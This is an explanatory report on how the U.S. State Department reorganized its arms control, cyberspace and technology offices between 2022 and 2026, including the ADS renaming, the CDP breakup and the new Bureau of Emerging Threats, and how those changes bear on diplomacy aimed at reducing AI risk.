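# The reorganization of the State Department's arms control and technology offices and its effect on AI risk reduction

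## What the State Department's arms control and technology offices do

The United States Department of State is responsible for foreign policy. It runs embassies, negotiates with other governments and represents the country in international bodies. Most of its work on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) has taken place in its arms control bureaus, which deal with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and in technology offices that it opened from 2022 onward. Between November 2023 and March 2026 the department reorganized nearly all of them. It renamed the arms control bureau and merged it with the nonproliferation bureau, broke up the cyberspace bureau, closed the technology envoy's office, laid off part of the staff and opened a Bureau of Emerging Threats whose remit includes AI.

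These offices conduct diplomacy meant to make harm from AI less likely, which can be called AI risk reduction. They do this through shared rules, talks between rivals, warnings of incidents and checks on compliance. Current and former officials disagree about whether the reorganization helped or hurt that work, and much of the disagreement is about rank, staffing and reporting lines.

### How the department is built

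The secretary of state heads the department, assisted by two deputy secretaries. Title 22 of the U.S. Code, which covers foreign relations, limits the department to six under secretaries and 24 assistant secretaries, and the Senate must confirm nearly all of them. Each under secretary supervises a group of bureaus, which officials call a "family" and identify by a letter. The T family reports to the Under Secretary for Arms Control and International Security, and the E family reports to the Under Secretary for Economic Growth, Energy, and the Environment. An assistant secretary usually leads each bureau, and deputy assistant secretaries each oversee some of its offices, where the specialists work.

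The State Department's bureaus are either regional or functional. Six regional bureaus and the bureau for international organizations oversee 279 posts abroad, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State* (2025), a briefing by Congress's nonpartisan research staff. Functional bureaus cover subjects such as arms control, cyberspace and AI across all countries. The T family had 1,099 people in May 2025, only about 6 percent of the department's domestic workforce of 18,730, according to the State Department's *Congressional Notification Transmittal Letter* (2025), the formal notice of the reorganization.

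Special envoys sit outside the department's regular hierarchy. A president or secretary who wants quick attention for one subject can appoint an envoy, who often reports directly to the secretary. An envoy who exercises significant legal authority normally needs Senate confirmation, but for the others the U.S. Code requires only 15 days' notice to Congress. This makes such an office easy to create or close. The Office of the Special Envoy for Critical and Emerging Technology (S/TECH), which coordinated diplomacy on AI, quantum computing and biotechnology, had no statute protecting it, whereas Congress had written the Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy (CDP) into law. That probably explains why a bureau called CDP still exists after 2025 and S/TECH does not.

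### Why an office's place matters

T, the office of the under secretary for arms control and international security, had the smallest personal staff of any under secretary with a policy portfolio in fiscal year 2024, according to *One Beneficial Idea in the Trump Administration's Plans* (Schwartz and Wier 2025). The next smallest staff was almost 50 percent larger than T's, and the largest was twice the size. Lowell Schwartz and Anthony Wier, who both served as deputy assistant secretaries on the nonproliferation side of the department, also wrote that the Foreign Service, the career diplomatic corps, dominates the department's decisions and that T has trouble attracting the Foreign Service's best officers.

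Rank also affects who can attend high-level meetings. By law the T under secretary may attend meetings of the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy, if the president allows it. An office director three levels down has no such right and depends on superiors to pass on a warning. Even the under secretary has had less influence in practice than this access suggests. According to Schwartz and Wier, administrations of both parties gave major arms control and nonproliferation negotiations to special envoys outside T, and some of those envoys ignored the specialists inside it. As an example of an argument T lost, they cite the government's removal of three Indian nuclear entities from an export control list in the last days of the Biden administration. They think a stronger T might have prevented it. This is a guess about a decision with many causes, made by two people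 who used to work in the T family, but the staffing figures are consistent with it.

Congress evidently thinks reporting lines matter too, since it placed the head of CDP under the deputy secretary. Before moving the post down to an under secretary, the secretary must consult two committees and send them a justification and a plan showing how the new reporting line will serve the bureau's duties. Secretary Marco Rubio proposed that move in 2025. In response, Senator Angus King, who had co-chaired the commission that first recommended the bureau, warned in Nextgov/FCW's *State Department moves cyber and intelligence bureaus under agencywide reorg* that splitting up the portfolio to concentrate on economic issues would weaken the bureau's authority on national security.

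Foreign governments also pay attention to rank and tend to match it, so a junior American lead usually gets a junior counterpart. What the American official can offer matters at least as much. Schwartz and Wier expected partner countries to take meetings with T more seriously once T controlled more security assistance, since refusing a nonproliferation request, for example, could then mean losing training or equipment.

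### What AI risk reduction asks of a foreign ministry

Negotiating rules is the most familiar of the four tasks. In February 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding set of principles for armed forces. Most of the work came after the text was written. Diplomats had to persuade other governments to endorse the declaration, and because it has no legal force, it depends on someone continuing to convene meetings.

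Talks with rivals have a more modest aim, which is for each side to learn what the other fears and whom to call. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, with no text to sign. Such meetings need people who understand the technology and people with the authority to speak about it, who are often not the same people.

Governments need a channel that is always open to warn each other of incidents. The State Department already runs one, the National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which exchanges arms control notifications with other governments around the clock. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use the link between their centers for cyber incidents as well. If an AI system malfunctioned in a way that another country could mistake for an attack, the government responsible would need to send a similar message over a channel both sides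 had already tested.

AI diplomacy has the least to build on when it comes to checking compliance. The working model comes from older arms control and nonproliferation work, where the department reports to Congress every year on whether other states are keeping their commitments. Analysts can do this for missiles partly because satellites can photograph silos. Software is far harder to observe from outside, and the Political Declaration has no inspectors. Anyone who wanted a verifiable AI agreement would first need people who know what past verification could detect.

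### Five questions for each change

An organization chart provides little evidence about any of this. When Rubio published his, the law and policy site Just Security pointed out that a chart cannot show how offices will be staffed or weakened, or whether they will keep their expertise and institutional memory. Five further questions help assess each change between 2022 and 2026.

- **Who holds the written mandate?** It may rest on a statute, a notice to Congress or only a secretary's instruction. A mandate in statute is the hardest to undo.
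- **Who has the expertise?** A function can move to a new bureau on paper while the people who performed it retire or lose their jobs.
- **How senior is the lead?** A confirmed assistant secretary, an acting official and an office director open different doors.
- **Which foreign partners have a standing channel?** A regular meeting or a tested communications link counts here. A single visit does not.
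- **What was produced?** This covers texts, endorsements, meetings held and warnings passed on.

Schwartz and Wier argue that the real obstacle to arms control is that Russia and China show little interest in negotiating seriously, which no reorganization in Washington will change. A year without agreements is therefore weak evidence against a reorganization, unless the department also lost the means to conclude them.

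### The changes from 2022 to 2026

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| April 2022 | CDP opens, reporting to the deputy secretary |
| January 2023 | S/TECH opens |
| 13 November 2023 | The department announces that the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance (AVC) is now the Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability (ADS) |
| 22 April 2025 | Rubio announces the reorganization plan |
| 29 May 2025 | The department sends Congress the formal notice |
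| July 2025 | ADS and the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation (ISN) merge into the Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation (ACN) |
| July 2025 | The department splits up CDP; a smaller bureau keeps the name |
| July 2025 | The department carries out a reduction in force, the formal procedure for abolishing positions and laying off the people in them |
| March 2026 | The Bureau of Emerging Threats (ET) formally launches |

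### The plan of 22 April 2025

Most of the changes in the table come from a plan that Rubio presented on 22 April 2025, after President Trump told federal agencies in February to prepare reorganizations and large-scale layoffs. FedScoop's *State Department reorganization impacts science, cyber bureaus* quotes Rubio calling the department "bloated, bureaucratic, and unable to perform its essential diplomatic mission". He said the plan would eliminate redundant offices, as well as programs that were not required by statute and did not fit the country's core interests. In *Marco Rubio unveils massive State Department overhaul*, Amiri, Lee and Knickmeyer (2025) reported for the Associated Press that the plan also arose partly from the need to house what remained of the U.S. Agency for International Development (USAID), the foreign aid agency that the administration was dismantling.

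In May, Rubio (2025), in *Statement Before the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations*, promised every bureau a clear mission and told senators that diplomats deserved "clear responsibilities and chains of command". According to The Foreign Service Journal's *State Department Unveils Reorganization Plan* (2025), he named two goals in the hearings, which were to have decisions made as close as possible to the embassies and to bring all the tools of foreign policy, including aid, together. He said that saving money was not the purpose.

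Just Security described the emphasis on regional bureaus as puzzling because those bureaus already had more influence than the functional ones. It suggested that many of the department's delays came from its procedures and had little to do with its structure. Little of the stated reasoning for the reorganization concerned AI. Rubio's case was about aid, ideology, overlap and the influence of the regional bureaus. The department said merging the two arms control bureaus would streamline work on nuclear policy and nonproliferation. The only rationale that directly touched on AI was a brief one for the new Bureau of Emerging Threats, which would "address novel and emerging security challenges".

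A fact sheet that the Associated Press obtained in April showed a plan to reduce the State Department's 734 bureaus and offices to 602, a net loss of 132, and to move another 137 elsewhere in the department. In late May, officials told Fox News that they would cut or merge 311 domestic offices, and CBS News, in *State Department planning to shrink U.S. staff by 3,400 in massive reorganization*, put the share at around 45 percent. The plan may have grown in between, but the two figures also measure different things. Merging two offices into one reduces the total by one but affects both offices.

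In a notice of more than 130 pages sent to Congress on 29 May, the department set a target date of 1 July and planned to cut up to 3,448 domestic staff through layoffs and voluntary departures. The T family would grow from three bureaus to five. *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices* (Kimball, 2025) had already given the same count, based on the April chart. The counterterrorism and international law enforcement bureaus would join the T family, ET would be new, and ADS and ISN would merge, after four earlier reshuffles since the late 1990s.

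Under the notice, AI-related work would go up three chains of command. ET, in the T family, would take three security offices from CDP and the emerging-challenges office from ADS, and would have teams for AI and lethal autonomous weapons. The rest of CDP would move to the E family with a commercial mandate and absorb the functions of S/TECH. The risk reduction center would move from the arms control bureau to the watch office of the Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR), the department's intelligence arm. Nextgov/FCW had reported in April that INR would come under ET, which would have kept the center close to the AI specialists, but on the notice's chart INR still reports to the secretary. If officials in the T and E families disagree about an AI question, the lowest-ranking official with authority over both is a deputy secretary.

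Congress split over the plan mostly along party lines. Senator Jim Risch, the Republican chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, welcomed it in April. Department officials briefed committee staff on 28 April, but House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats (2025) wrote to Rubio on 16 May that his department's failure to answer their questions was "unacceptable". They also wrote that the law required consultation on any reorganization and that some of his changes might need legislation. On 29 May the department sent Congress the notice, which said it did not currently plan to propose any changes to the law. It published a new organization chart in July.

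## The arms control bureau's new name in November 2023

On 13 November 2023 the State Department announced that the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance (AVC) had become the Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability (ADS). Accounts often date the change to 2024, probably because some coverage and the first budget under the new name came out that year. The Foreign Service Journal (2024), for example, reported the renaming in its January–February issue but gave the right date. Mallory Stewart, the assistant secretary who had led AVC, stayed on as head of ADS.

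The department said the new name "reflects the full scope of this Bureau's long-standing work" and its role in dealing with new technologies, according to a statement reproduced in the trade newsletter WTTL's *Monniker Makeover for Arms Control Bureau*. Sputnik's *US State Dept. Says Renamed Its Bureau of Arms Control to Address* (2023) reports the department as saying that the bureau's core functions would stay the same. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and a poor authority on American policy, but the department's budget documents support this claim.

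### What the four words mean

The new name replaced "verification" and "compliance" with "deterrence" and "stability". Verification means gathering evidence about whether a state is doing what it agreed to do, through inspections, data exchanges or satellite images. Assessing compliance means judging from that evidence whether the state is keeping the agreement. Stewart described how compliance judgments depend on verification when she spoke to Kimball and Giacomo (2024), in *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control*. American intelligence agencies believed that at the end of 2023 Russia was still within the limits of New START, the last treaty capping the two largest nuclear arsenals. But Russia had suspended the treaty, and without its verification procedures the department was less confident in its compliance assessments.

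Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to attack by convincing it that an attack would do it more harm than good. Extended deterrence covers allies as well. The United States, for instance, undertakes to defend Japan, with nuclear weapons if necessary. In arms control, stability means that neither rival would gain by striking first in a crisis and neither feels pressed to build more weapons to keep up.

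The new name fit late 2023 better because a government can pursue deterrence and stability without an agreement, but can only verify compliance with one that exists. Russia had suspended New START, pulled out of the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, and withdrawn its ratification of the nuclear test ban. The name also suited AI, where there was no treaty to verify. However, a department that drops verification from the bureau's name may also stop maintaining the skills that a future agreement would need.

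The old name dated from October 2010, when the department reorganized its arms control bureaus. It renamed its Bureau of Verification, Compliance and Implementation and moved several offices into it from the nonproliferation bureau, according to Golan-Vilella's *State Dept. Restructures Arms Control Bureaus*. The stated aim was to clarify responsibilities and bring arms control, verification and compliance into a single bureau.

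### Staff, money and legal duties

Only the bureau's name changed in 2023. The best evidence is the U.S. State Department's *Congressional Budget Justification Appendix 1* (2024), an itemized request to Congress for fiscal year 2025. The fiscal 2023 figures describe the bureau under its old name, because that fiscal year ended six weeks before the announcement. The last row of the table comes from a companion volume, the U.S. State Department and USAID's *State and USAID Appendix 2* (2024).

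| | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 (estimate) | Fiscal 2025 (request) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions in the bureau | 138 | 138 | 138 |
| In the verification office | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| In the office that handled AI | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| In the risk reduction center | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| Operating budget, with salaries | $36.9 million | $36.9 million | $41.3 million |
| Separate foreign assistance funds | $35 million | not given | $38 million |

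The 2024 estimate deserves little weight because it repeats the 2023 total exactly, probably as a placeholder until Congress finished that year's budget. The 2025 request is more informative. The department published it four months after the renaming and asked for no change in the number of positions in any of the bureau's offices. It printed all the columns under the bureau's new name, so it may have retitled an office too.

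About $3.4 million of the requested $4.4 million increase was for pay raises and shared building and computer costs, and $50,000 was for an advisory board. The remaining $1 million was for arms control with Russia and China, including work on a successor to New START. The department expected these talks to need 10 to 15 of the bureau's staff on long assignments, plus two to four lawyers and eight to ten linguists. It requested no new positions or program money for AI, although new technology was half of its explanation for the name.

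Verification kept its funding. The foreign assistance money in the table pays for the nuclear test ban treaty's monitoring network and for work against chemical weapons, including verification. The department asked for $3 million more of this money than in 2023. ADS also kept the Key Verification Assets Fund, which supports research into tools for checking agreements, and two of the bureau's five strategic goals still concerned verification.

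A press release cannot change duties that Congress set by law, such as producing the annual compliance report. The department's list of what ADS did still began with negotiating agreements and verifying compliance with them.

The bureau's public description of itself did change. In August 2022, more than a year before deterrence and stability entered the bureau's name, the mission statement on the U.S. State Department's *Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance* page opened with "deterring conflict and enhancing strategic stability". It also included a commitment to build support for verification across the government and mentioned missile defense and cyber capabilities. By July 2024, the mission statement on the department's *Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability* (2024) page had dropped verification, missile defense and cyber capabilities and added AI and quantum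 computing. This change is the best documentary support for the view that verification had lost standing, although the budget from the same year is evidence against it.

### Old work and new claims

Most of the duties in the November statement were longstanding, as the department claimed. When the bureau was still called AVC, the State Department's inspector general had recommended that it strengthen its capacity to lead on extended deterrence, strategic stability and compliance in several parts of Asia. Thomas DiNanno, who became under secretary for arms control in 2025, had earlier helped run AVC. ICDS's *Thomas G. DiNanno*, a biography from an Estonian think tank, lists missile defense, outer space and extended deterrence talks with Japan, South Korea and Australia as part of his work there. ADS held talks with the same three allies.

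Crisis communication had the most staff of the bureau's old duties. The National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which the renaming did not change, had 22 of the bureau's 138 positions. It exchanged more than 9,000 government messages a year with over 55 foreign partners, in seven languages. The messages covered missile launches, large military exercises, the destruction of chemical weapons and international cyberattacks.

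The department's newer claims were that the bureau had "grown its capacity" to deal with AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, and that it was helping to establish norms of responsible behavior in outer space, in cyberspace and for AI. The AI work predated the new name, since the United States had launched the Political Declaration on military AI nine months earlier. But few people worked on it. *Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability (ADS)*, a profile by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, lists AI as one of several subjects of the Office of Emerging Security Challenges. The office's 17 positions also had to cover space security, missile defense cooperation, the polar regions and strategic stability in cyberspace.

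### Two readings of the change

Advocates of nuclear deterrence welcomed the name. Curtis McGiffin, a retired Air Force colonel at the National Institute for Deterrence Studies, wrote in Global Security Review's *The Bureau of Arms Control, Verification, and Compliance Has Been Renamed* that the new name acknowledged deterrence's role in global stability. He wanted the bureau to go further and change how it measured success, because he thought signing many agreements was no achievement if the agreements were bad.

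McGiffin still supported verification. One of his three maxims was that parties will eventually cheat on any agreement that lacks rigorous and regular verification. The other two were that an agreement must meet its parties' security needs and that all parties must want it equally. He observed that verification and compliance work had already shrunk drastically as governments suspended, ended or left their treaties. By his account, the department's change followed this decline rather than causing it.

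Arms control groups do not seem to have argued publicly that the new name signaled a retreat from verification, though the two names easily suggest one. The Arms Control Association would have been a natural critic. Its director, Daryl Kimball, and the editor of its magazine, Carol Giacomo, interviewed Stewart on 4 April 2024. They introduced the bureau as "recently renamed" and pressed her hard on the test ban treaty and on China, but the published transcript contains no question about the name.

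### Stewart's priorities in 2024

The interview is a fair test of both readings because Stewart was describing the bureau's work less than five months after the announcement. She spoke at length about verification and compliance, and in the transcript she never used the word "deterrence" in an answer, partly because of the topics the interviewers chose. The U.S. State Department's *Assistant Secretary Stewart Travels to United Kingdom and Finland* (2024) lists deterrence among the subjects of a November trip, so it was certainly part of her diplomacy that year. Even so, her answers suggest that she had not given up on verification.

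Her account of relations with Russia and China was mostly about offers that had produced no agreement. In September 2023 the United States sent Russia a diplomatic note suggesting possible arrangements for after New START. Russia rejected it three months later, citing American support for Ukraine. On 6 November 2023, a week before the renaming, Stewart held the first arms control talks with China in several years. Among other things, the United States proposed an agreement to notify each other of missile test launches, which China already had with Russia. By April China had not taken it up. The renaming presumably did not affect either country's response.

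Stewart argued that states dealing with new technology should first agree on what behavior is harmful and make binding law only once they can check compliance. Her model was the American campaign to end destructive tests of missiles against satellites. Some 155 countries had supported a UN resolution on the subject, and 37 had made a national commitment. Other governments can detect such a test because the missile rises from the ground and the test leaves debris in orbit. She contrasted this with the treaty on space weapons that Russia and China had long proposed, which she said had no agreed definition of a weapon and no means of verification.

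Stewart applied the same standard to AI. When asked whether there was a place for a binding agreement on its military uses, she answered "Eventually, yes", but said that governments did not yet agree on what counts as AI and that the technology might make a treaty outdated almost at once. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can update its lists of chemicals as technology changes, but they already agree on what a chemical is. Stewart denied that the United States was resisting binding rules as such. A skeptic could still reply that her standard suited a government that preferred voluntary principles, because no AI agreement could meet it soon.

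If her standard was sincere, the department needed people working out how to verify an AI agreement. The 2025 budget request had no line for that work. The department described the results of its verification fund in terms of agreements on weapons of mass destruction and listed AI separately, under norms and help for partner countries. This gap matters more for AI risk reduction than the missing word in the bureau's name, and nothing suggests the renaming caused it.

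### The last figures before the merger

In a spending plan of 16 June 2025, the State Department gave ADS $13.5 million for fiscal 2025, not counting salaries. That was about 10 percent less than the $14.9 million it got the year before, and roughly a quarter less than the $17.8 million the bureau had sought for the same costs in March 2024. The department was moving money from many bureaus, not just ADS, to cover a payroll shortfall, and funding for policy and support bureaus as a group fell by 16 percent.

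The plan did not update the number of positions in ADS, so the 138 in the 2025 request is the latest official figure. It counts authorized positions, not employees, and the federal hiring freeze of January 2025 probably left some positions empty. The often-quoted figures of 141 employees (2014) and $31.2 million (fiscal 2013) are out of date. The June plan was explicitly a pre-reorganization baseline, and within weeks the department had merged ADS into a new bureau.

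## The cyberspace bureau and the technology envoy's office, 2022 to 2025

The arms control bureau was one of several State Department offices that worked on AI. Two others, the cyberspace bureau (CDP) and the technology envoy's office (S/TECH), were new. Secretary Antony Blinken announced plans for both in October 2021. The Hill reported that the head of CDP and the envoy would each answer to Deputy Secretary Wendy Sherman for the first year.

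### Why Blinken wanted both

The department and Congress had already disagreed about how to organize this work. In 2011 the department created the post of coordinator for cyber issues, the country's top cyber diplomat, which Chris Painter held until 2017. In January 2019 members of Congress introduced a bill to put international cybersecurity, the digital economy and internet freedom in one office. Five months later the first Trump administration told Congress it planned to create a narrower bureau for cyberspace security and the security side of emerging technologies. Love-Grayer (2025), in *Cyber Diplomacy*, recounted this history to a House subcommittee. She is a director at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

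Blinken chose the broad version. CDP opened in April 2022 to deal with national security, economic opportunity and American values in cyberspace, according to the department's announcement, which HSToday reprinted. It had three policy units, for cyberspace security, communications policy and digital freedom, and a fourth unit for strategy, programs and communications. According to PubKGroup, Blinken said he was creating a bureau and an envoy together because the structure would provide "greater leadership and accountability" in dealing with other agencies and foreign governments.

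S/TECH followed on 3 January 2023. The State Department's *Establishing the Office of the Special Envoy for Critical and Emerging Technology* (2023) said that new technologies had become an integral part of foreign policy and that competition to develop them was intensifying. The office was to provide expertise, develop and coordinate policy on AI, advanced computing, quantum technology and biotechnology, and deal with foreign partners on these subjects. It was also to work closely with the bureaus that already handled them.

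An ambassador headed CDP. Jennifer Bachus, a career diplomat, ran the bureau until the Senate confirmed Nathaniel Fick, a retired Marine officer and technology executive, in September 2022. The announcement of S/TECH named a deputy envoy, Seth Center, to build the office, but no envoy. However, S/TECH came to report directly to the secretary, while CDP reported to the deputy secretary.

S/TECH led the department's AI strategy and coordinated its internal work on AI. CDP dealt with AI as part of its wider work on cyberspace and digital policy. CDP officials told GAO that the two offices overlapped, for example where AI policy met internet governance. The arms control bureau handled military AI, so a foreign government could have reason to talk to three American offices about the same technology.

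### What the law requires

Congress wrote CDP into law as part of the annual defense act on 23 December 2022, eight months after the bureau opened. The idea had support in both parties. Politico Pro's *The State Department's Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy* names Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, as the legislation's primary sponsor.

Under the U.S. Code, the president appoints the head of CDP, subject to Senate confirmation, and the head has the rank of ambassador. The law makes the head the department's principal cyberspace policy official and an adviser to the secretary, and says the head should have demonstrated competence in both cyber policy and diplomacy. It also lets the secretary hire up to 25 people for cyber positions outside the usual competitive rules, which was useful because the bureau competed with technology companies for staff.

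The law gives the bureau's head 20 duties, including leading the department's cybersecurity diplomacy, coordinating with foreign governments after cyber incidents that threaten national security, and protecting human rights online. AI is not among them. CDP handles AI only because the secretary may assign the bureau other matters, and a secretary can presumably withdraw such an assignment. The law therefore protects the bureau and its ambassador much better than it protects their work on AI.

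The provision's rules on the reporting line have a similar gap. Before moving the head of CDP down to report to an under secretary, the secretary must justify the move to Congress and consult other agencies and the relevant parts of the department. The secretary must also send Congress a plan for the new reporting line at least 15 days before the change, covering the security, economic and human rights sides of cyber diplomacy. The provision sets no comparable conditions for moving the offices beneath the head, and those moves mattered more in 2025.

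A separate section of the U.S. Code required an international cyberspace and digital policy strategy within a year of the act becoming law. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 22, §10302*, the government must also update the strategy within a year of each new president taking office.

### What the two offices produced on AI

The strategy came out in May 2024, about five months late. The State Department's *United States International Cyberspace & Digital Policy Strategy* was meant to guide the department for three to five years. Its central idea was "digital solidarity", which meant that countries should work together on shared goals, help each other build capacity and support each other against attacks. The strategy had four areas of action:

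- an open and secure digital ecosystem
- compatible approaches to data and digital governance among partners
- responsible behavior by states in cyberspace
- stronger digital and cyber capacity in partner countries

The strategy's chapter on governing AI warns that AI may develop and spread even faster than the internet did. Most of the risks it names are social and economic, such as discrimination, lost privacy, disinformation, economic instability and surveillance by authoritarian governments. It also notes that AI can help both attackers and defenders in cyberspace, and that an adversary can corrupt the data a system depends on. Military AI gets one sentence, about new capabilities that may lack human rights protections and other safeguards.

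The chapter proposes cooperation with allies, partners and emerging economies to address these risks, but not talks with rivals or a way to warn other governments of AI incidents. Shared rules among friendly governments can prevent harm, so this is still AI risk reduction, but it leaves out the dangers that arms control specialists worry about most, such as a malfunction that a rival mistakes for an attack.

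In July 2024 CDP followed with a *Risk Management Profile for Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy (CDP)*. The guidance was voluntary. The most prominent American text on AI at the United Nations was the General Assembly's first resolution on the subject, adopted by consensus in March 2024. The United States led the negotiations, but several parts of the government contributed, so the resolution is weak evidence of what either office could do alone.

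Agreements on other technologies are easier to trace. In 2022 the department worked with Denmark on the Copenhagen Pledge on Tech for Democracy, which drew signatories from over 100 countries. In February 2024 the United States and nine other governments endorsed principles for developing 6G, the next generation of wireless networks. None of the agreements Love-Grayer cited in her testimony was specifically about AI.

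Direct dealings with rivals were a smaller part of the offices' work. Fick confronted Chinese officials about intrusions into American infrastructure, and Center helped lead the American delegation at the Geneva talks on AI in May 2024. CDP's regular contacts were mostly with friendly governments. In 2024, for instance, Fick took part in a cyber and digital dialogue with Japan and the Philippines.

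CDP also trained diplomats from the rest of the department. It aimed to have a trained cyber and digital officer at every embassy by the end of 2024, and by March 2025 more than 250 officers had gone through its training. This may have been as useful for AI as any of the documents, because an embassy needs someone who can explain an American proposal on AI and notice when the host government is developing its own.

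### What GAO found

GAO reviewed the plans for a cyber bureau twice before CDP existed. It found in September 2020 that the department had not involved other agencies in its narrower 2019 plan, and in January 2021 that the department had not shown it used data and evidence to develop the plan. The department acted on both findings. It consulted White House officials and the departments of Defense, Commerce and Homeland Security, and it spent months studying gaps in its staffing and skills before it settled on CDP. By comparison, the 2025 plan had a target date ten weeks after Rubio announced it.

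For its third review, in January 2024, GAO examined the bureau in operation. State Department officials told GAO that moving to a bureau with an ambassador had reduced bureaucracy and made cyber diplomacy more visible. They also said that roles remained unclear, partly because the department had deliberately shared cyber work among several bureaus. CDP had 108 positions and about $24 million a year. It needed more staff, and Fick acknowledged that it would be hard to compete with private employers for people with the right skills.

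Love-Grayer testified on 29 April 2025, a week after Rubio presented his plan. She said CDP had raised the profile of cyber diplomacy, but it was too early to know whether it was making measurable progress toward the goals of the 2024 strategy. GAO had not assessed that progress, so its work does not show that CDP was a proven success, as some supporters claim, or that it had failed.

### The breakup in July 2025

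Fick left in January 2025, and Bachus took over again as acting head. In April, when Rubio's chart placed the bureau under the economic under secretary, the bureau was still working on international agreements against commercial spyware, according to Defense One's *Read the State Department's new org chart*. In July the department laid off nine to 11 CDP staff, removed Bachus and divided the bureau. Cybersecurity Dive reported where each part would go, citing four people familiar with the plan.

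| Unit | Work | Destination |
|---|---|---|
| International Cyberspace Security | Norms for states, joint responses to cyberattacks | ET, in the T family |
| International Information and Communications Policy | Internet governance, technical standards, the digital economy | Stayed in CDP |
| Program team of the strategy unit | Foreign cyber aid | Stayed in CDP |
| Strategy and communications team of the same unit | Planning, press and public diplomacy | Personal staff of the economic under secretary |
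| Office of the Coordinator for Digital Freedom | Human rights and internet freedom | In effect closed; many of its staff moved to the staff of the public diplomacy under secretary |

CDP moved to the E family and no longer reported to the deputy secretary. One of Cybersecurity Dive's sources called it "effectively dismantled". Another said the work had "ground to a halt", though that described the first days after the layoffs. The security unit was also moving to a bureau that did not formally exist yet. Security Today's *State Department Launches Bureau of Emerging Threats* (2026) reported the bureau's launch eight months later.

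The department notified Congress that the smaller CDP would absorb S/TECH and two science offices. The July layoffs eliminated the jobs of all five of S/TECH's civil servants, and it was unclear what would happen to the remaining Foreign Service officers. CDP would take over S/TECH's subjects with few of the people who had worked on them.

Plans for the science offices had changed during the spring. In late April the department told the staff of its Office of Science and Technology Cooperation, about 20 people, that it would probably close their office and abolish their positions. McKenzie (2025), in *State Department Poised to Close S&T Cooperation Office*, found no apparent plan at the time to merge it into another unit, though S/TECH and the science adviser's office were rumored to face consolidation. The cooperation office negotiated and oversaw thousands of scientific agreements, including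 one with China that does not renew automatically. An employee told McKenzie that some of the government's top experts in quantum technology and biotechnology worked there. Absorbing an office like this could have strengthened CDP only if the experts moved too.

The 2024 strategy treated security, the economy and human rights as parts of one policy. The breakup divided the staff responsible for them among three under secretaries. By statute, the head of CDP still leads the department's cybersecurity diplomacy, but the specialists who do most of that work are now in ET.

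### Duplication and turf

A department spokesperson defended the reorganization to Cybersecurity Dive by saying that many of the offices due to close "had served an outdated purpose", had strayed from their original purpose "or were simply duplicative". The statement was about the reorganization as a whole and fits CDP and S/TECH only in part. It is hard to see how their purposes were outdated when CDP was three years old, S/TECH was two and a half, and both worked on technologies that the administration itself considered vital.

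The charge of duplication is stronger. CDP's own officials had told GAO that they overlapped with S/TECH on AI, and the digital freedom unit worked on some of the same issues as the department's human rights bureau. Moving S/TECH's work into CDP was a reasonable way to deal with the first overlap, since someone designing the department from scratch might well have given AI to one office.

Painter objected to the other half of the change, the separation of the cyberspace security unit from the communications policy unit. He called it "short-sighted and illogical" because cyber and digital issues depend on each other, and said that putting the units in separate, lower reporting chains was "a recipe for turf wars". He added that other governments and companies had praised the department for having a single office to contact. Painter had held the top cyber post before CDP existed and had no job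 in the bureau to protect, so he is more credible than most of its defenders.

His objection applies to AI at least as well as to cybersecurity. If a partner government wants to buy American AI systems and learn how to keep them from being stolen or misused, CDP handles the sale and ET handles the misuse. The two bureaus report to different under secretaries with different priorities. The reorganization removed the overlap on AI between CDP and S/TECH but created another between CDP and ET. The new overlap is probably harder to manage because it divides officials between a commercial mission and a security mission, which the old one did not.

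A defender of the plan could answer that the old structure never had a single office for AI, since S/TECH and the arms control bureau were always outside CDP. There is also a case for putting cyber specialists next to arms control specialists, who have decades of experience negotiating with hostile governments. The result resembles the security bureau that the first Trump administration proposed in 2019. But one person familiar with the 2025 plan doubted that its designers had reasoned this way, and told Cybersecurity Dive that cybersecurity was "not 'emerging'" and that the placement raised the question of whether they understood the subject.

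A split could quickly harm incident response. CDP had a new program to send partners rapid help after a cyberattack. Its experts and their support staff had worked in the same bureau, and one source said it was unclear whether the program would remain effective now that they were separated. A similar response to an AI incident would need the same combination of technical advice, money and diplomatic contacts.

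Former staff describe a wider loss. The 2026 notsoforeignpolicy essay *Tech Diplomacy, Interrupted*, by a former State Department employee, reports Brian Street's argument that CDP worked because it combined policy with foreign aid. Street was the bureau's deputy director for communications until the department dismissed him. He says Chinese equipment was usually cheaper, so the bureau subsidized alternatives, including European ones, for countries that could not have afforded them otherwise. The essay also says that CDP had set up training with universities and think tanks. Expecting cuts, its author gave up a place on a year-long CDP fellowship and left the department before the fellowship began.

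Both have personal reasons to regret the breakup, and their account shows that it was not the only cause of the damage. Six months before the breakup, in January 2025, the White House had suspended foreign aid, which Street's former colleague says stopped the department's work overnight. The essay calls for Congress to enforce the law that created CDP. Enforcement would be easiest for the duties the statute names and harder for AI, which it does not mention.

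### CDP's work on AI in 2026

S/TECH's subjects now belong to the Office of Emerging and Critical Technology Policy, which is inside CDP. According to a 2026 State Department job notice, the office "formulates and coordinates" foreign policy on AI, quantum technology, biotechnology and communications technology. This is close to S/TECH's old mandate, so the function formally survived, but at a lower rank. S/TECH reported to the secretary, while the head of CDP, an under secretary and a deputy secretary stand between the secretary and the new office's director. The notice also shows that the department was filling at least one position in the office.

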